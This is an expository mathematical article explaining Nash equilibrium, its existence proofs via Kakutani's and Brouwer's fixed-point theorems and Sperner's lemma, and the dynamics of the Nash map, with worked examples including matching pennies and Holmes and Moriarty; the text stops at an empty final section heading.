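# Nash's existence theorem and how players might reach an equilibrium without a coordinator

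## Games, strategies and what an equilibrium is

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several people do. It covers chess, poker and two firms deciding how much to produce. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would do better by switching strategies while the rest kept theirs. John Nash set out the idea in about a page in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), when he was a graduate student at Princeton. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), he developed the theory at length and gave a second, simpler proof that every finite game has at least one equilibrium.

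### Games and strategies

A finite game has $n$ players. Each player $i$ has a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function $p_i$, which assigns a number to every combination of pure strategies the players might choose. The numbers stand for whatever the player cares about, which may be money, winning, or somebody else's welfare. They also have to reflect the player's attitude to risk, because the theory compares gambles by their average payoff. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, traces the justification for this to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1947 that a person whose choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the average of some numerical scale.

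A pure strategy is one definite course of action. In a game of a single move it is that move, while in chess it is a complete plan with a reply for every position that could arise. Von Neumann worked out this notion of a strategy in 1928. As Myerson explains, a complete plan already contains all the player's reactions to the others, so the player can fix it before the game begins. A game with many moves thus reduces to one in which every player picks a plan once, without seeing the others' plans.

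A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. Here $s_i$ denotes a mixed strategy of player $i$, and $s_i(a)$ is the probability it gives to the pure strategy $a$. These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) notes that a pure strategy is itself a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on a single course of action.

A profile $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ lists one strategy for each player. The players randomise independently, so the probability of any combination of pure strategies is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. If one player picks Heads with probability $x$ and another with probability $y$, both pick Heads with probability $xy$. Player $i$'s expected payoff $p_i(s)$ is the average of player $i$'s payoffs over all combinations, each weighted by its probability.

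Two more pieces of notation make it possible to talk about a change of mind. Let $(s; t_i)$ be the profile that results when player $i$ switches to $t_i$ and everyone else stays with $s$. Let $p_{ia}(s)$ be what player $i$ would expect from switching to the pure strategy $a$ for certain. A player's expected payoff is then a weighted average of what the pure strategies would earn:

$$p_i(s) = \sum_a s_i(a)\, p_{ia}(s).$$

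### Best responses and Nash's test

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff available against given strategies of the others. A profile is an equilibrium if every player's strategy in it is a best response to the rest, that is, if for every player $i$

$$p_i(s) = \max_{t_i}\, p_i(s; t_i).$$

In 1950 Nash worded the definition slightly differently, describing an equilibrium as a profile that "counters" itself. One profile counters another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second.

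The equilibrium condition applies only to changes by one player at a time, so an equilibrium can be bad for everybody if escaping it would require two players to change strategy together. The condition also permits ties, where a player would do equally well by switching. In one of Nash's examples, both players receive 1 if both choose their first strategy, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing their second strategy is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone still gets nothing. But neither player has any reason to stay there, and Nash labels it an example of instability.

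To check whether $s$ is an equilibrium, it is enough to compare each player's payoff $p_i(s)$ with the finitely many numbers $p_{ia}(s)$, even though a player with at least two pure strategies has infinitely many mixed ones to switch to. The formula for $p_i(s)$ shows that the payoff from a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs from pure strategies. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no mixed strategy does better than the best pure strategy.

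The same formula yields a test that is easier still to apply. Suppose that a player's three pure strategies would earn 5, 5 and 3 against what the others are doing, and that the player uses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 4.6. Shifting the last 0.2 onto either of the other two strategies would raise it to 5, so the original mixture was not a best response. The average reaches the maximum only when no weight at all rests on anything below the maximum. Hence Nash's test: a profile is an equilibrium if and only if each player gives positive probability only to pure strategies that are best responses. In symbols,

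$$\text{if } s_i(a) > 0, \text{ then } p_{ia}(s) = \max_b\, p_{ib}(s).$$

A player who mixes in equilibrium is therefore indifferent among the strategies in the mixture, because each gives the same maximum payoff. Equilibrium also requires that no strategy left out of the mixture give a higher payoff than those in it.

### Two games

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

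| | Column: Heads | Column: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

There is no equilibrium in which either player's choice is certain. If Row always shows heads, Column's only best response is tails, but Row would then do better by showing tails. The other cases fail in the same way. Both players must therefore mix, and by Nash's test both must be indifferent between heads and tails. Suppose Row shows heads with probability $x$ and Column does so with probability $y$. Row expects $y - (1-y) = 2y - 1$ from heads and $1 - 2y$ from tails, and these are equal only when $y = 1/2$. The same calculation for Column gives $x = 1/2$. In the only equilibrium, then, each player shows heads with probability $1/2$ and has an expected payoff of zero.

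If Column plays half and half, then heads, tails and every mixture of them earn Row the same on average, so all of them are best responses. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) remarks that in a single match it does not really matter which strategy the first player chooses. Half and half is still Row's only equilibrium strategy, because Column could exploit any other mixture.

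The second game has no conflict. Each player chooses 1 or 2. If both choose 1, each gets a payoff of 2. If both choose 2, each gets a payoff of 1. If their choices differ, they get nothing.

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players choosing 1 is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 2. Both choosing 2 is also an equilibrium, even though both players would prefer the first, because a player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1.

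The game also has a third equilibrium, in which both players mix. Let $y$ be the probability that Column chooses 1. Row expects $2y$ from choosing 1 and $1-y$ from choosing 2, so Row is indifferent exactly when $2y = 1 - y$, which gives $y = 1/3$. Row's only best response is 1 if $y$ is higher and 2 if it is lower. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed equilibrium each player chooses 1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3. The players then make different choices with probability 4/9, and each expects 2/3, less than in either pure equilibrium. No equilibrium has only one player mixing, because the only best response to a certain choice is to match it.

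The players put the smaller probability on the more rewarding choice because each player's probabilities must keep the other player indifferent. In a mixed equilibrium of this kind, a player's payoffs therefore determine the opponent's probabilities rather than the player's own. If Row's payoff from meeting at 1 rises to 5 while Column's stays at 2, Row's probabilities do not change. Row is now indifferent when $5y = 1 - y$, so Column chooses 1 with probability only 1/6.

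### Before Nash

People had found particular equilibria long before anyone defined the concept in general. In 1838 Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, imagined two owners of identical mineral springs selling in the same market, where the price falls as total sales rise. Each owner chooses the output that maximizes his own income given the other's output, and in the solution both do this at once. Cournot called it "very essential" that the owners act independently, because if they came to an agreement they would restrict sales as a monopolist does and both earn more. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, gives an example in which the price is 8 minus total output. If the owners agree to sell 2 units each, each earns 8, while in equilibrium each sells 8/3 units and earns about 7.1. Each owner can gain by breaking the agreement,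 because he earns about 8.9 if he sells 8/3 units while the other still sells 2.

Cournot modelled a single market. Von Neumann proved the first general theorem in 1928, for two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. According to the reconstruction in Kjeldsen's (2001) *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, he asked how much a player can guarantee against the worst the opponent might do. He proved that, with mixed strategies allowed, the most one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold that player down. In matching pennies that amount is zero, and a player guarantees it by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. For these games the theorem is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium, but Myerson points out that von Neumann stated it in terms of guaranteed amounts rather than two strategies each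 best against the other, and in that form it could not be extended to other games. In the coordination game, for example, Row can guarantee 2/3 by choosing 1 with probability 1/3, but preparing for the worst makes little sense against an opponent who loses whenever Row does.

For games with more than two players, or without the zero-sum condition, von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) supposed that players would form coalitions, and studied how a coalition might divide its winnings. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) says that this cooperative theory, with its side payments and binding agreements, takes up fully half of the book. Nash assumed the opposite, that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". Harsanyi, an economist who shared the Nobel prize with Nash, defined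 a non-cooperative game slightly differently in the 1994 seminar, as one without enforceable agreements or irrevocable threats. His definition allows players to talk as much as they like, so long as nothing they say binds them.

### Existence and attainment

Nash's definition raises two separate questions. The first is whether a given game has any equilibrium. This is a purely mathematical question, and the answer is not obvious, since matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The second is how players who choose separately, without a coordinator, would come to play an equilibrium. In the coordination game, Row may choose 1, expecting the first equilibrium, while Column chooses 2, expecting the second. Both then get nothing, even though each chose a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium.

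For a long time, economists did not separate the question of what an equilibrium is from the question of how players reach it. Cournot had suggested that the owners in his model reach the solution by adjusting their outputs in turn, each taking the other's latest output as fixed. Critics found this account implausibly short-sighted, and in 1949 the economist William Fellner rejected both the account and the equilibrium. Streb objects that a point can still be the equilibrium even if the account of how players get there is poor. Likewise, a proof that an equilibrium exists does not explain how players reach it. According to Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, this was a large part of why economists neglected Nash's idea through the 1950s and 1960s. They most wanted to explain how and why an economy arrives at equilibrium, and his definition did not help them do that.

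## Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists

Nash proved that an equilibrium exists by using maps that take each profile to a profile. A fixed point is a profile that the map sends to itself. If a map's fixed points are exactly the equilibria of the game, then any theorem proving that the map has a fixed point also proves that the game has an equilibrium. Nash used this approach in three different proofs between November 1949 and October 1950.

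We can picture profiles as points in space. If Row and Column have two pure strategies each, a profile is a point $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the probability that Row uses the first strategy and $y$ is the probability that Column does. The profiles then fill a square. A single player's mixed strategies fill a line segment if the player has two pure strategies, a triangle if there are three, and a tetrahedron if there are four, with the pure strategies at the corners. Mathematicians call these shapes simplices, and the space of profiles combines one simplex per player. In every finite game this space is bounded, includes its boundary, and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

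### Best responses as sets

In his note of January 1950, Nash matched each profile with the set of all profiles that counter it. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when it belongs to its own set. Shizuo Kakutani had proved in 1941 that, under certain conditions, such a set-valued map has a point that lies in its own set. Nash credited David Gale with suggesting the use of Kakutani's theorem.

The space of profiles has the shape the theorem requires. The sets of best responses must also meet three conditions. First, each set must be nonempty, which holds because at least one of the finitely many pure strategies must have the highest payoff. Second, each set must be convex, which holds because a mixture of two best responses earns the same highest payoff and is therefore also a best response.

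The last condition is that the map has a closed graph, which means that if the profiles $P_1, P_2, \dots$ approach $P$, the profiles $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ approach $Q$, and each $Q_k$ counters $P_k$, then $Q$ counters $P$. Suppose $Q$ did not counter $P$. Then some player would have a strategy that did strictly better against $P$ than that player's strategy in $Q$. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so for large $k$ the same strategy would also do strictly better against $P_k$ than the player's strategy in $Q_k$. This contradicts the assumption that $Q_k$ counters $P_k$.

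Matching pennies shows why Nash used sets of best responses. If Column shows heads with probability $y$ below 1/2, Row's only best response is tails, and if $y$ is above 1/2, Row's only best response is heads. When $y$ is 1/2, every mixture of the two is a best response, so the graph of Row's best responses has a vertical segment at $y = 1/2$, running from probability 0 to probability 1.

Selecting a single best response at each point would be simpler, but the resulting map may have no fixed point. An older and more elementary theorem, published by L. E. J. Brouwer around 1911, guarantees a fixed point for every continuous map from such a space to itself. It does not apply here because a single-valued best response has to jump from 0 to 1 somewhere. Suppose that both players in matching pennies break ties in favour of heads. Each then always responds with certain heads or certain tails, so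 a fixed point would have to be one of the four pure profiles, none of which is an equilibrium. Breaking ties half and half would work in this game, but only because the equilibrium happens to be half and half.

In his doctoral dissertation of May 1950, Nash replaced the jump with a continuous change. For each whole number $\lambda$, he defined a continuous map that gives weight to every pure strategy whose payoff is within $1/\lambda$ of the best. The weight is proportional to how far inside that margin the payoff lies. In matching pennies, Row's probability of heads then rises steeply but continuously from 0 to 1 as $y$ goes from $1/2 - 1/(4\lambda)$ to $1/2 + 1/(4\lambda)$. Each of these maps has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. As $\lambda$ grows, some sequence of the fixed points converges, and Nash proved that its limit is an equilibrium.

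He had to take the limit of the fixed points because, as he noted, the limit of the maps is discontinuous and may not have a fixed point. The limiting map gives equal weight to all of a player's best responses. If matching pennies is changed so that Row gets 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, Column shows heads with probability 1/3 in the only equilibrium. The limiting map can only give Column a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1, so this equilibrium is not a fixed point of it.

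### The Nash map

In his 1951 paper, Nash used a single continuous map whose fixed points are the equilibria, and he called the proof "a considerable improvement" on his first. The map shifts some probability towards every pure strategy that would do better than the player's current strategy, rather than sending the player to a best response. Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007) therefore call it a better response map in *Dynamics of the Nash Map*.

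Take any profile $s$. The gain of player $i$ from the pure strategy $a$ is the amount by which switching to $a$ would raise the player's expected payoff, or zero if it would not raise it:

$$g_{ia}(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; p_{ia}(s) - p_i(s)\bigr).$$

The Nash map $T$ adds these gains to the player's probabilities and then divides by the new total, so that they sum to 1 again:

$$s_i'(a) = \frac{s_i(a) + g_{ia}(s)}{1 + \sum_b g_{ib}(s)}.$$

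In the coordination game, where meeting at 1 gives each player a payoff of 2 and meeting at 2 gives each a payoff of 1, suppose that both players choose each number with probability 1/2. A player's expected payoff is 1 from choosing 1, 0.5 from choosing 2, and 0.75 from the current mixture. The gains are therefore 0.25 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 2. Both players change their probability of choosing 1 from 0.5 to $0.75/1.25 = 0.6$, and their probability of choosing 2 from 0.5 to $0.5/1.25 = 0.4$.

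The proof has four steps.

First, $T$ takes profiles to profiles, because the new weights are not negative and sum to 1. It is also continuous, because its formula uses only sums, products, a maximum with zero, and division by a number that is at least 1, all of which are continuous. The maximum puts a kink in the graph, but $T$ is still continuous there.

Second, every equilibrium is a fixed point. In an equilibrium, no pure strategy does better than the player's current strategy, so all gains are zero and the formula reduces to $s_i'(a) = s_i(a)$.

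Third, every fixed point is an equilibrium. Suppose that $T$ leaves $s$ unchanged, and consider one player $i$. The player's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in use, meaning those with positive probability. They can't all lie above their own average. So the least profitable strategy in use, call it $a$, earns no more than $p_i(s)$, and its gain is zero. Since $s$ is fixed, the formula for $a$ gives

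$$s_i(a) = \frac{s_i(a)}{1 + \sum_b g_{ib}(s)}.$$

Because $s_i(a)$ is positive, the denominator must be 1, so the gains add up to zero. No gain is negative, so each one is zero. Therefore no pure strategy would give player $i$ a higher payoff than $s_i$, so no mixed strategy would either. The same reasoning applies to every player, so $s$ is an equilibrium.

Finally, Brouwer's theorem gives $T$ a fixed point, so the game has an equilibrium.

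The third step would fail if $a$ were not in use. A strategy with probability 0 and no gain stays at 0 whatever the denominator is, so we can't infer anything about the other gains from it. It also matters that $T$ adds gains to the probabilities instead of only rescaling them, because a map that only rescaled them could never bring in an unused strategy. Suppose that in the coordination game Row chooses 1 for certain and Column chooses 2 for certain, so that both get nothing. A rescaling map would leave this profile fixed. Under $T$, Row's gain from choosing 2 is 1, so Row moves to choosing each strategy with probability 1/2. Column's gain from choosing 1 is 2, so Column moves to choosing 1 with probability 2/3.

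### Brouwer's theorem by counting

Almost all the difficulty of the argument is in Brouwer's theorem. The theorem is easy to see in one dimension. A continuous function $f$ from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself starts at or above the diagonal line $f(x) = x$, because $f(0)$ is at least 0, and ends at or below it, because $f(1)$ is at most 1. The function must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and any point where it does is a fixed point. Streb draws Cournot's example of two springs this way. If price is 8 minus total output and one owner sells $D$, the other's best output is $4 - D/2$, and the first owner's best reply to that is $2 + D/4$. The line $2 + D/4$ crosses the diagonal at $D = 8/3$, which is each owner's equilibrium output.

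In two dimensions a curve can go around a point, so crossing a line is no longer enough. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, prove the general case with a counting lemma that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928. Take a triangle, cut it into small triangles, and put a label 1, 2 or 3 on every corner of every small triangle. The three corners of the large triangle get 1, 2 and 3. A point on one of its sides must take one of the two labels at the ends of that side. Points inside may have any label. Sperner's lemma is that an odd number of the small triangles, and hence at least one, have all three labels. Here is a labelled triangle with nine small ones:

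```
            3
           / \
          3---3
         / \ / \
        1---2---2
       / \ / \ / \
      1---2---1---2
```

We can treat each small triangle as a room, and each edge with a 1 at one end and a 2 at the other as a door. A room has one door if it has all three labels, two doors if its labels are 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2, and no doors otherwise. If we add up the doors room by room, the total is therefore odd exactly when the number of rooms with all three labels is odd.

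We can also count this total door by door. An interior door belongs to two rooms and counts twice, while a door on the outside of the large triangle counts once. So the total is odd exactly when the number of outside doors is odd. All outside doors are on the bottom side, because the left side has no 2 and the right side has no 1. Along the bottom, the labels begin with 1 and end with 2, so they switch an odd number of times. The drawing has three outside doors and four interior ones, for a total of $3 + 8 = 11$. Five rooms have two doors each, and one room, at the left of the middle row, has all three labels and a single door.

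Jiang and Leyton-Brown describe the same count as a walk through the rooms. Someone who enters through the leftmost door at the bottom and always leaves a room by its other door reaches the fully labelled room after passing through two others. Someone who enters by the middle door passes through three rooms and comes out at the bottom right. No walk can go in a circle or split, since no room has more than two doors. Each walk that starts and ends outside uses two outside doors, and the number of outside doors is odd, so at least one walk must end inside.

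The argument extends to higher dimensions one dimension at a time. In a tetrahedron, the rooms are small tetrahedra and the doors are triangles with the labels 1, 2 and 3. The outside doors all lie on one face, and their number is odd by the result just proved for triangles.

To get from labels to fixed points, we describe each point of the triangle by three nonnegative weights $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ that sum to 1. Let $f$ be a continuous map from the triangle to itself. We give each grid point $x$ a label $i$ for which $x_i > 0$ and $f(x)_i \le x_i$. Such an $i$ always exists, because if $f$ increased every positive weight, the new weights would sum to more than 1. The labels satisfy Sperner's rule because a corner has only one positive weight and a point on a side has at most two.

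By the lemma, some small triangle has all three labels. At one of its corners $f$ does not increase the first weight, at another the second, and at the remaining corner the third. Finer and finer grids give smaller and smaller fully labelled triangles. Since the large triangle is bounded and includes its boundary, some sequence of these small triangles closes in on a single point $z$. By continuity, $f(z)_i \le z_i$ for all three weights. The weights in $z$ and in $f(z)$ both sum to 1, so none can be smaller in $f(z)$ than in $z$, and therefore $f(z) = z$.

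One gap remains, because the space of profiles is usually a product of several simplices rather than a single simplex. For two players with two strategies each, it is a square. Jiang and Leyton-Brown close the gap by placing the square inside a triangle and stretching it along rays from an interior point until it fills the triangle. The stretching and its inverse are both continuous, so a continuous map from the square to itself without a fixed point would yield such a map for the triangle.

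Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, handle the product differently. They scale down each player's probabilities and join them into one list that sums to 1, which is a point of a larger simplex. To convert back, they divide each player's block of the list by its total. This fails if a block is all zeros, so they first move the point slightly towards the centre where necessary. Given a map $f$ from profiles to profiles, they define a map of the larger simplex that converts a point to a profile, applies $f$, and converts the result back. Brouwer's theorem gives this map a fixed point, and converting that point to a profile gives a fixed point of $f$.

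In July 2026, Lyu and Li published a proof of Nash's theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every inference, so the proof's correctness is beyond reasonable dispute. They start from a combinatorial theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf, which also rests on rooms, doors and a parity count but replaces the geometry of small triangles with orderings of the grid points. The proof has 4,768 lines in five files. Scarf's theorem takes up 2,600 of them, and only 584 cover the part specific to games, which includes expected payoffs, the Nash map and its fixed points.

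The parity count has a counterpart for equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) recall in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that every non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. Matching pennies has one, and the coordination game has three. A two-player game is degenerate if some strategy that mixes $k$ pure strategies has more than $k$ pure best responses, which requires a numerical coincidence among the payoffs. Nash's example of instability, where the players get 1 if both choose their first strategy and nothing otherwise, is degenerate because both of a player's strategies are best responses to an opponent who is certain to choose the second strategy. That game has exactly two equilibria.

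### What the assumptions do

Each assumption of the theorem has a place in the proof, and if we drop it, we can find a game without an equilibrium.

Without mixed strategies, the only profiles in matching pennies are the four corners of the square. This set is not convex, and a map can send the corners around in a cycle, leaving none fixed. The best-response map does this because the losing player always wants to turn their coin over.

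The theorem also depends on players judging a mixture by its average payoff. Suppose that the players of matching pennies dislike randomising, so that showing heads with probability $x$ lowers a player's payoff by $c\,x(1-x)$, with $c > 0$. This penalty is zero for a pure strategy. Some pure strategy then beats every genuine mixture, however small $c$ is, so any equilibrium would have to be pure. But no pure profile is an equilibrium, so the game has none. Kakutani's theorem does not apply because the set of best responses to a half-and-half opponent contains only the two pure strategies, and so is not convex.

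Finiteness keeps the space of profiles bounded and closed. A game with infinitely many strategies may have no equilibrium. For example, two players each name a whole number, and the player with the larger number gets 1 and the other gets 0, or each gets 1/2 if they tie. Whatever mixed strategy the opponent uses, a player can get an expected payoff as close to 1 as desired by naming a number large enough that the opponent is very unlikely to match or exceed it. Both players would therefore have to expect 1 in an equilibrium, but their payoffs always sum to 1, so no equilibrium exists, even in mixed strategies. The limit step of the proof fails here because the probability can shift towards ever larger numbers without converging to a strategy.

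A game with infinitely many pure strategies can still have an equilibrium. Cournot's owners choose from a continuous range of outputs, so Nash's 1951 theorem doesn't cover their game, but later versions cover many such games. An equilibrium exists if there are finitely many players, each player's set of strategies is convex, bounded and closed, payoffs are continuous, and the strategies that yield at least a given payoff against given opponents' strategies always form a convex set. The other requirements don't suffice without continuity. If the two players instead name numbers from 0 to 1, and the larger number wins except that 1 loses to every smaller number, the strategies form a closed, bounded interval, but the game has no equilibrium, for the same reason as the game with whole numbers. Payoffs are discontinuous because a player's prospects improve as the number rises towards 1 and then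 collapse at 1.

Nash's method has a limit because some more demanding kinds of equilibrium cannot always be represented as the fixed points of a continuous map. The fixed points of such a map form a closed set, meaning that if a sequence of them converges, its limit is also a fixed point. Equilibria form a closed set, but quasi-strict equilibria, in which every player gives positive probability to every pure best response, may not. The quasi-strict condition rules out Nash's unstable equilibrium, because the players there leave a best response unused. In another of Nash's examples, each player's payoff depends only on the other's choice, so every profile is an equilibrium and a fixed point of the Nash map. The quasi-strict equilibria of that game are the profiles in which both players give every pure strategy positive probability. A sequence of these profiles can converge to one in which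 a player gives some pure strategy probability 0, so they do not form a closed set, and no continuous map can have exactly these profiles as its fixed points.

Henk Norde proved in 1999 that all two-player games have quasi-strict equilibria, and *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2026) gives a much simpler proof. Hansen and Nie built a continuous map in a similar way to Nash, but they showed how to extract a quasi-strict equilibrium from any fixed point rather than requiring the fixed points themselves to be quasi-strict equilibria. Games with three or more players may have no quasi-strict equilibrium.

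### Symmetric equilibria

Nash also used the same map to prove that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of the players, their strategies or both that leaves all the payoffs unchanged. The coordination game has one symmetry, which exchanges the two players. Matching pennies has a symmetry that swaps heads and tails for both players at once. A profile is symmetric if every symmetry of the game leaves it unchanged. Nash studied such profiles at Gale's suggestion.

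The proof restricts the Nash map $T$ to the set of symmetric profiles. This set is not empty, because a profile in which all players give equal probability to all their pure strategies is unchanged by any relabelling. Any weighted average of two symmetric profiles is symmetric, and so is the limit of a sequence of them, so the set is convex and closed. Since $T$ depends only on payoffs and probabilities, not on names, relabelling a profile and then applying $T$ has the same effect as applying $T$ and then relabelling. $T$ therefore takes symmetric profiles to symmetric profiles, and Brouwer's theorem gives it a fixed point in the set.

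No calculation is needed to find an equilibrium of matching pennies. Some equilibrium must stay the same when heads and tails are exchanged, and the only profile that does is the one in which both players show heads with probability 1/2.

A symmetric equilibrium can be worse for the players than other equilibria. Suppose that two people each choose one of two meeting places, and each gets 1 if they meet at either place and 0 if they don't. Both going to the first place is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second. But exchanging the names of the places turns one of these equilibria into the other, so neither is symmetric in Nash's sense. In the symmetric equilibrium, each person chooses either place with probability 1/2, and they meet only half the time. To do better, they need to distinguish the places by something other than the payoffs.

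### Why the proof is not a procedure

Nash's argument proves that a fixed point exists but gives no method by which the players could reach one. The last step in the proof of Brouwer's theorem uses a convergent sequence of small triangles, with no rule for choosing it. The earlier steps are more concrete, since walking through the doors of a sufficiently fine grid leads to a fully labelled room, and thus to a profile that $T$ barely moves and at which no player can gain much by switching. Such a profile may still be far from any exact equilibrium.

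The walk may also be long. A player with ten pure strategies has about 4 trillion mixed strategies whose probabilities are whole percentages, and a grid for the full game must combine the mixed strategies of all the players. Computer scientists call the class of search problems that such walks solve PPAD. Computing the labels also requires every player's payoffs, so players who each know only their own could not take the walk, though a coordinator who knew all the payoffs could take it and announce the result.

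The Nash map $T$ raises the probability of actions that would have given a higher payoff, so it resembles a rule that players could use to adjust their strategies. But the existence of a fixed point does not guarantee that applying $T$ repeatedly from any starting point will lead to one. Rotating a disc by a quarter turn, for example, is a continuous map that fixes the centre, but repeating it never brings any other point closer to it.

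Matching pennies behaves worse than the disc. Suppose that Row shows heads with probability 0.6 and Column with probability 0.5. Row is indifferent and has no gains. Column, who wants the coins to differ, expects 0.2 from tails and 0 from the current mixture, so Column's probability of heads falls to $0.5/1.2$, or about 0.417. Row now has a reason to move towards tails as well, and the process continues:

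| Applications of $T$ | Row's probability of heads | Column's probability of heads | Distance from (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.417 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.181 |

The profile goes round the equilibrium and moves away from it. We can work out where it ends up. If Row starts at $1/2 + d$ and Column at 1/2, then after two steps Row is at exactly 1/2 and Column is below 1/2 by

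$$\frac{2d}{1 + 4d}.$$

The next two steps have the same effect with the roles exchanged, and the pattern continues around the square. The distance from equilibrium nearly doubles every two steps when $d$ is small, and stops changing at $d = 1/4$. The sequence from (0.6, 0.5) therefore approaches a cycle of eight profiles, one of which has Row at 3/4 and Column at 1/2. Biggar and colleagues mention that the continuous-time version of the process is also known to cycle.

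The size of the steps has no meaning in the game either. Multiplying all payoffs in the coordination game by ten would not change the players' choices between gambles or the equilibria. But the gain of 0.25 at (1/2, 1/2) would become 2.5, and $T$ would take both players to a probability of about 0.86 for choosing 1 instead of 0.6. Nash needed only the map's fixed points, which do not depend on the scale.

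Becker and colleagues found that for two players with two strategies each, repeated application of the map behaves in one of three ways, which Kitchens (2008) describes in *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*. The behaviour is trivial if a player has a dominant strategy, one that is better whatever the other player does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In games like matching pennies it is elliptic, meaning motion around a point. In games like chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants to swerve only if the other does not, it is hyperbolic, meaning that near the mixed equilibrium, profiles approach along some directions and move away along others.

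In the coordination game, repeating the map can lead to an equilibrium, but which one depends on the starting point. If both players begin by choosing 1 with probability 0.5, that probability rises to 0.6, 0.697 and 0.772, and keeps rising towards 1. If both begin at 0.3, it falls to 0.291 in the first step and keeps falling towards the equilibrium in which both choose 2 and each gets half as much as when both choose 1. They stay at the mixed equilibrium only if both start at exactly 1/3.

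## Reasoning about what the other player thinks

Two players who meet only once cannot adjust their strategies from one round to the next. Each has to work out beforehand what the other will do, knowing that the other is trying to do the same. Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this difficulty with an episode from the Sherlock Holmes stories in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. According to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, his 1935 article on perfect foresight prompted the mathematician Eduard Čech to direct him to von Neumann's work on games. Von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed the Holmes episode as a game in their 1944 book.

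### Holmes and Moriarty

Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. As it pulls out, he sees Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, on the platform. Holmes assumes Moriarty will hire a special train and overtake him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Each man must decide where to get off without knowing the other's decision, and if they get off at the same station, Holmes dies.

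Holmes would like to go to Dover. Moriarty can foresee this and go to Dover too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can also foresee that and stop at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover. This reasoning can repeat forever, because each conclusion is right only as long as the other man has not thought of it. Reasoning further than the opponent does not guarantee success either, since a man who reasons one step further wins, but one who reasons three steps further makes the wrong choice.

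Von Neumann and Morgenstern modeled this story as a zero-sum game. *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* (Carter, 1988), a short paper on their treatment, reproduces the following payoffs to Moriarty.

| | Holmes: Dover | Holmes: Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty: Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty: Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Killing Holmes is worth 100 to Moriarty. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, Moriarty's payoff is 0, because Holmes is alive but still in England. If Holmes reaches Dover alone, he escapes completely and Moriarty's payoff is −50.

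In every cell, one man would rather have chosen the other station, so any equilibrium must be mixed. Let $q$ be the probability that Holmes goes to Dover. Moriarty expects $100q$ from Dover and $-50q + 100(1-q) = 100 - 150q$ from Canterbury, so he is indifferent when $q = 0.4$. Now let $p$ be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. Moriarty's average payoff is $150p - 50$ if Holmes goes to Dover and $100 - 100p$ if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. Holmes wants this payoff to be low, and he is indifferent when $p = 0.6$. In the only equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6, and Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6. Moriarty catches Holmes with probability 0.48, Holmes survives at Canterbury with probability 0.36, and he escapes to the Continent with probability 0.16.

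The numbers are a matter of judgement, as Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* points out, and the answer depends on them. If Moriarty minded Holmes escaping to the Continent no more than missing him at Canterbury, the −50 would become 0 and both men would choose each station with probability 1/2. The extra loss makes Moriarty choose Dover more often, so Holmes goes there less often, even though he most wants to reach it.

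In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go on to Dover. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that Conan Doyle had given each man his more probable choice, but they thought it misleading that Holmes wins outright, since he was "as good as 48% dead" when the train left London. Carter finds the footnote extraordinary. The 48% is a chance calculated before the journey, and after it Holmes is either alive or dead. A story in which he survives at Canterbury is consistent with an equilibrium that gives this outcome a probability of 0.36.

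### How an equilibrium stops the regress

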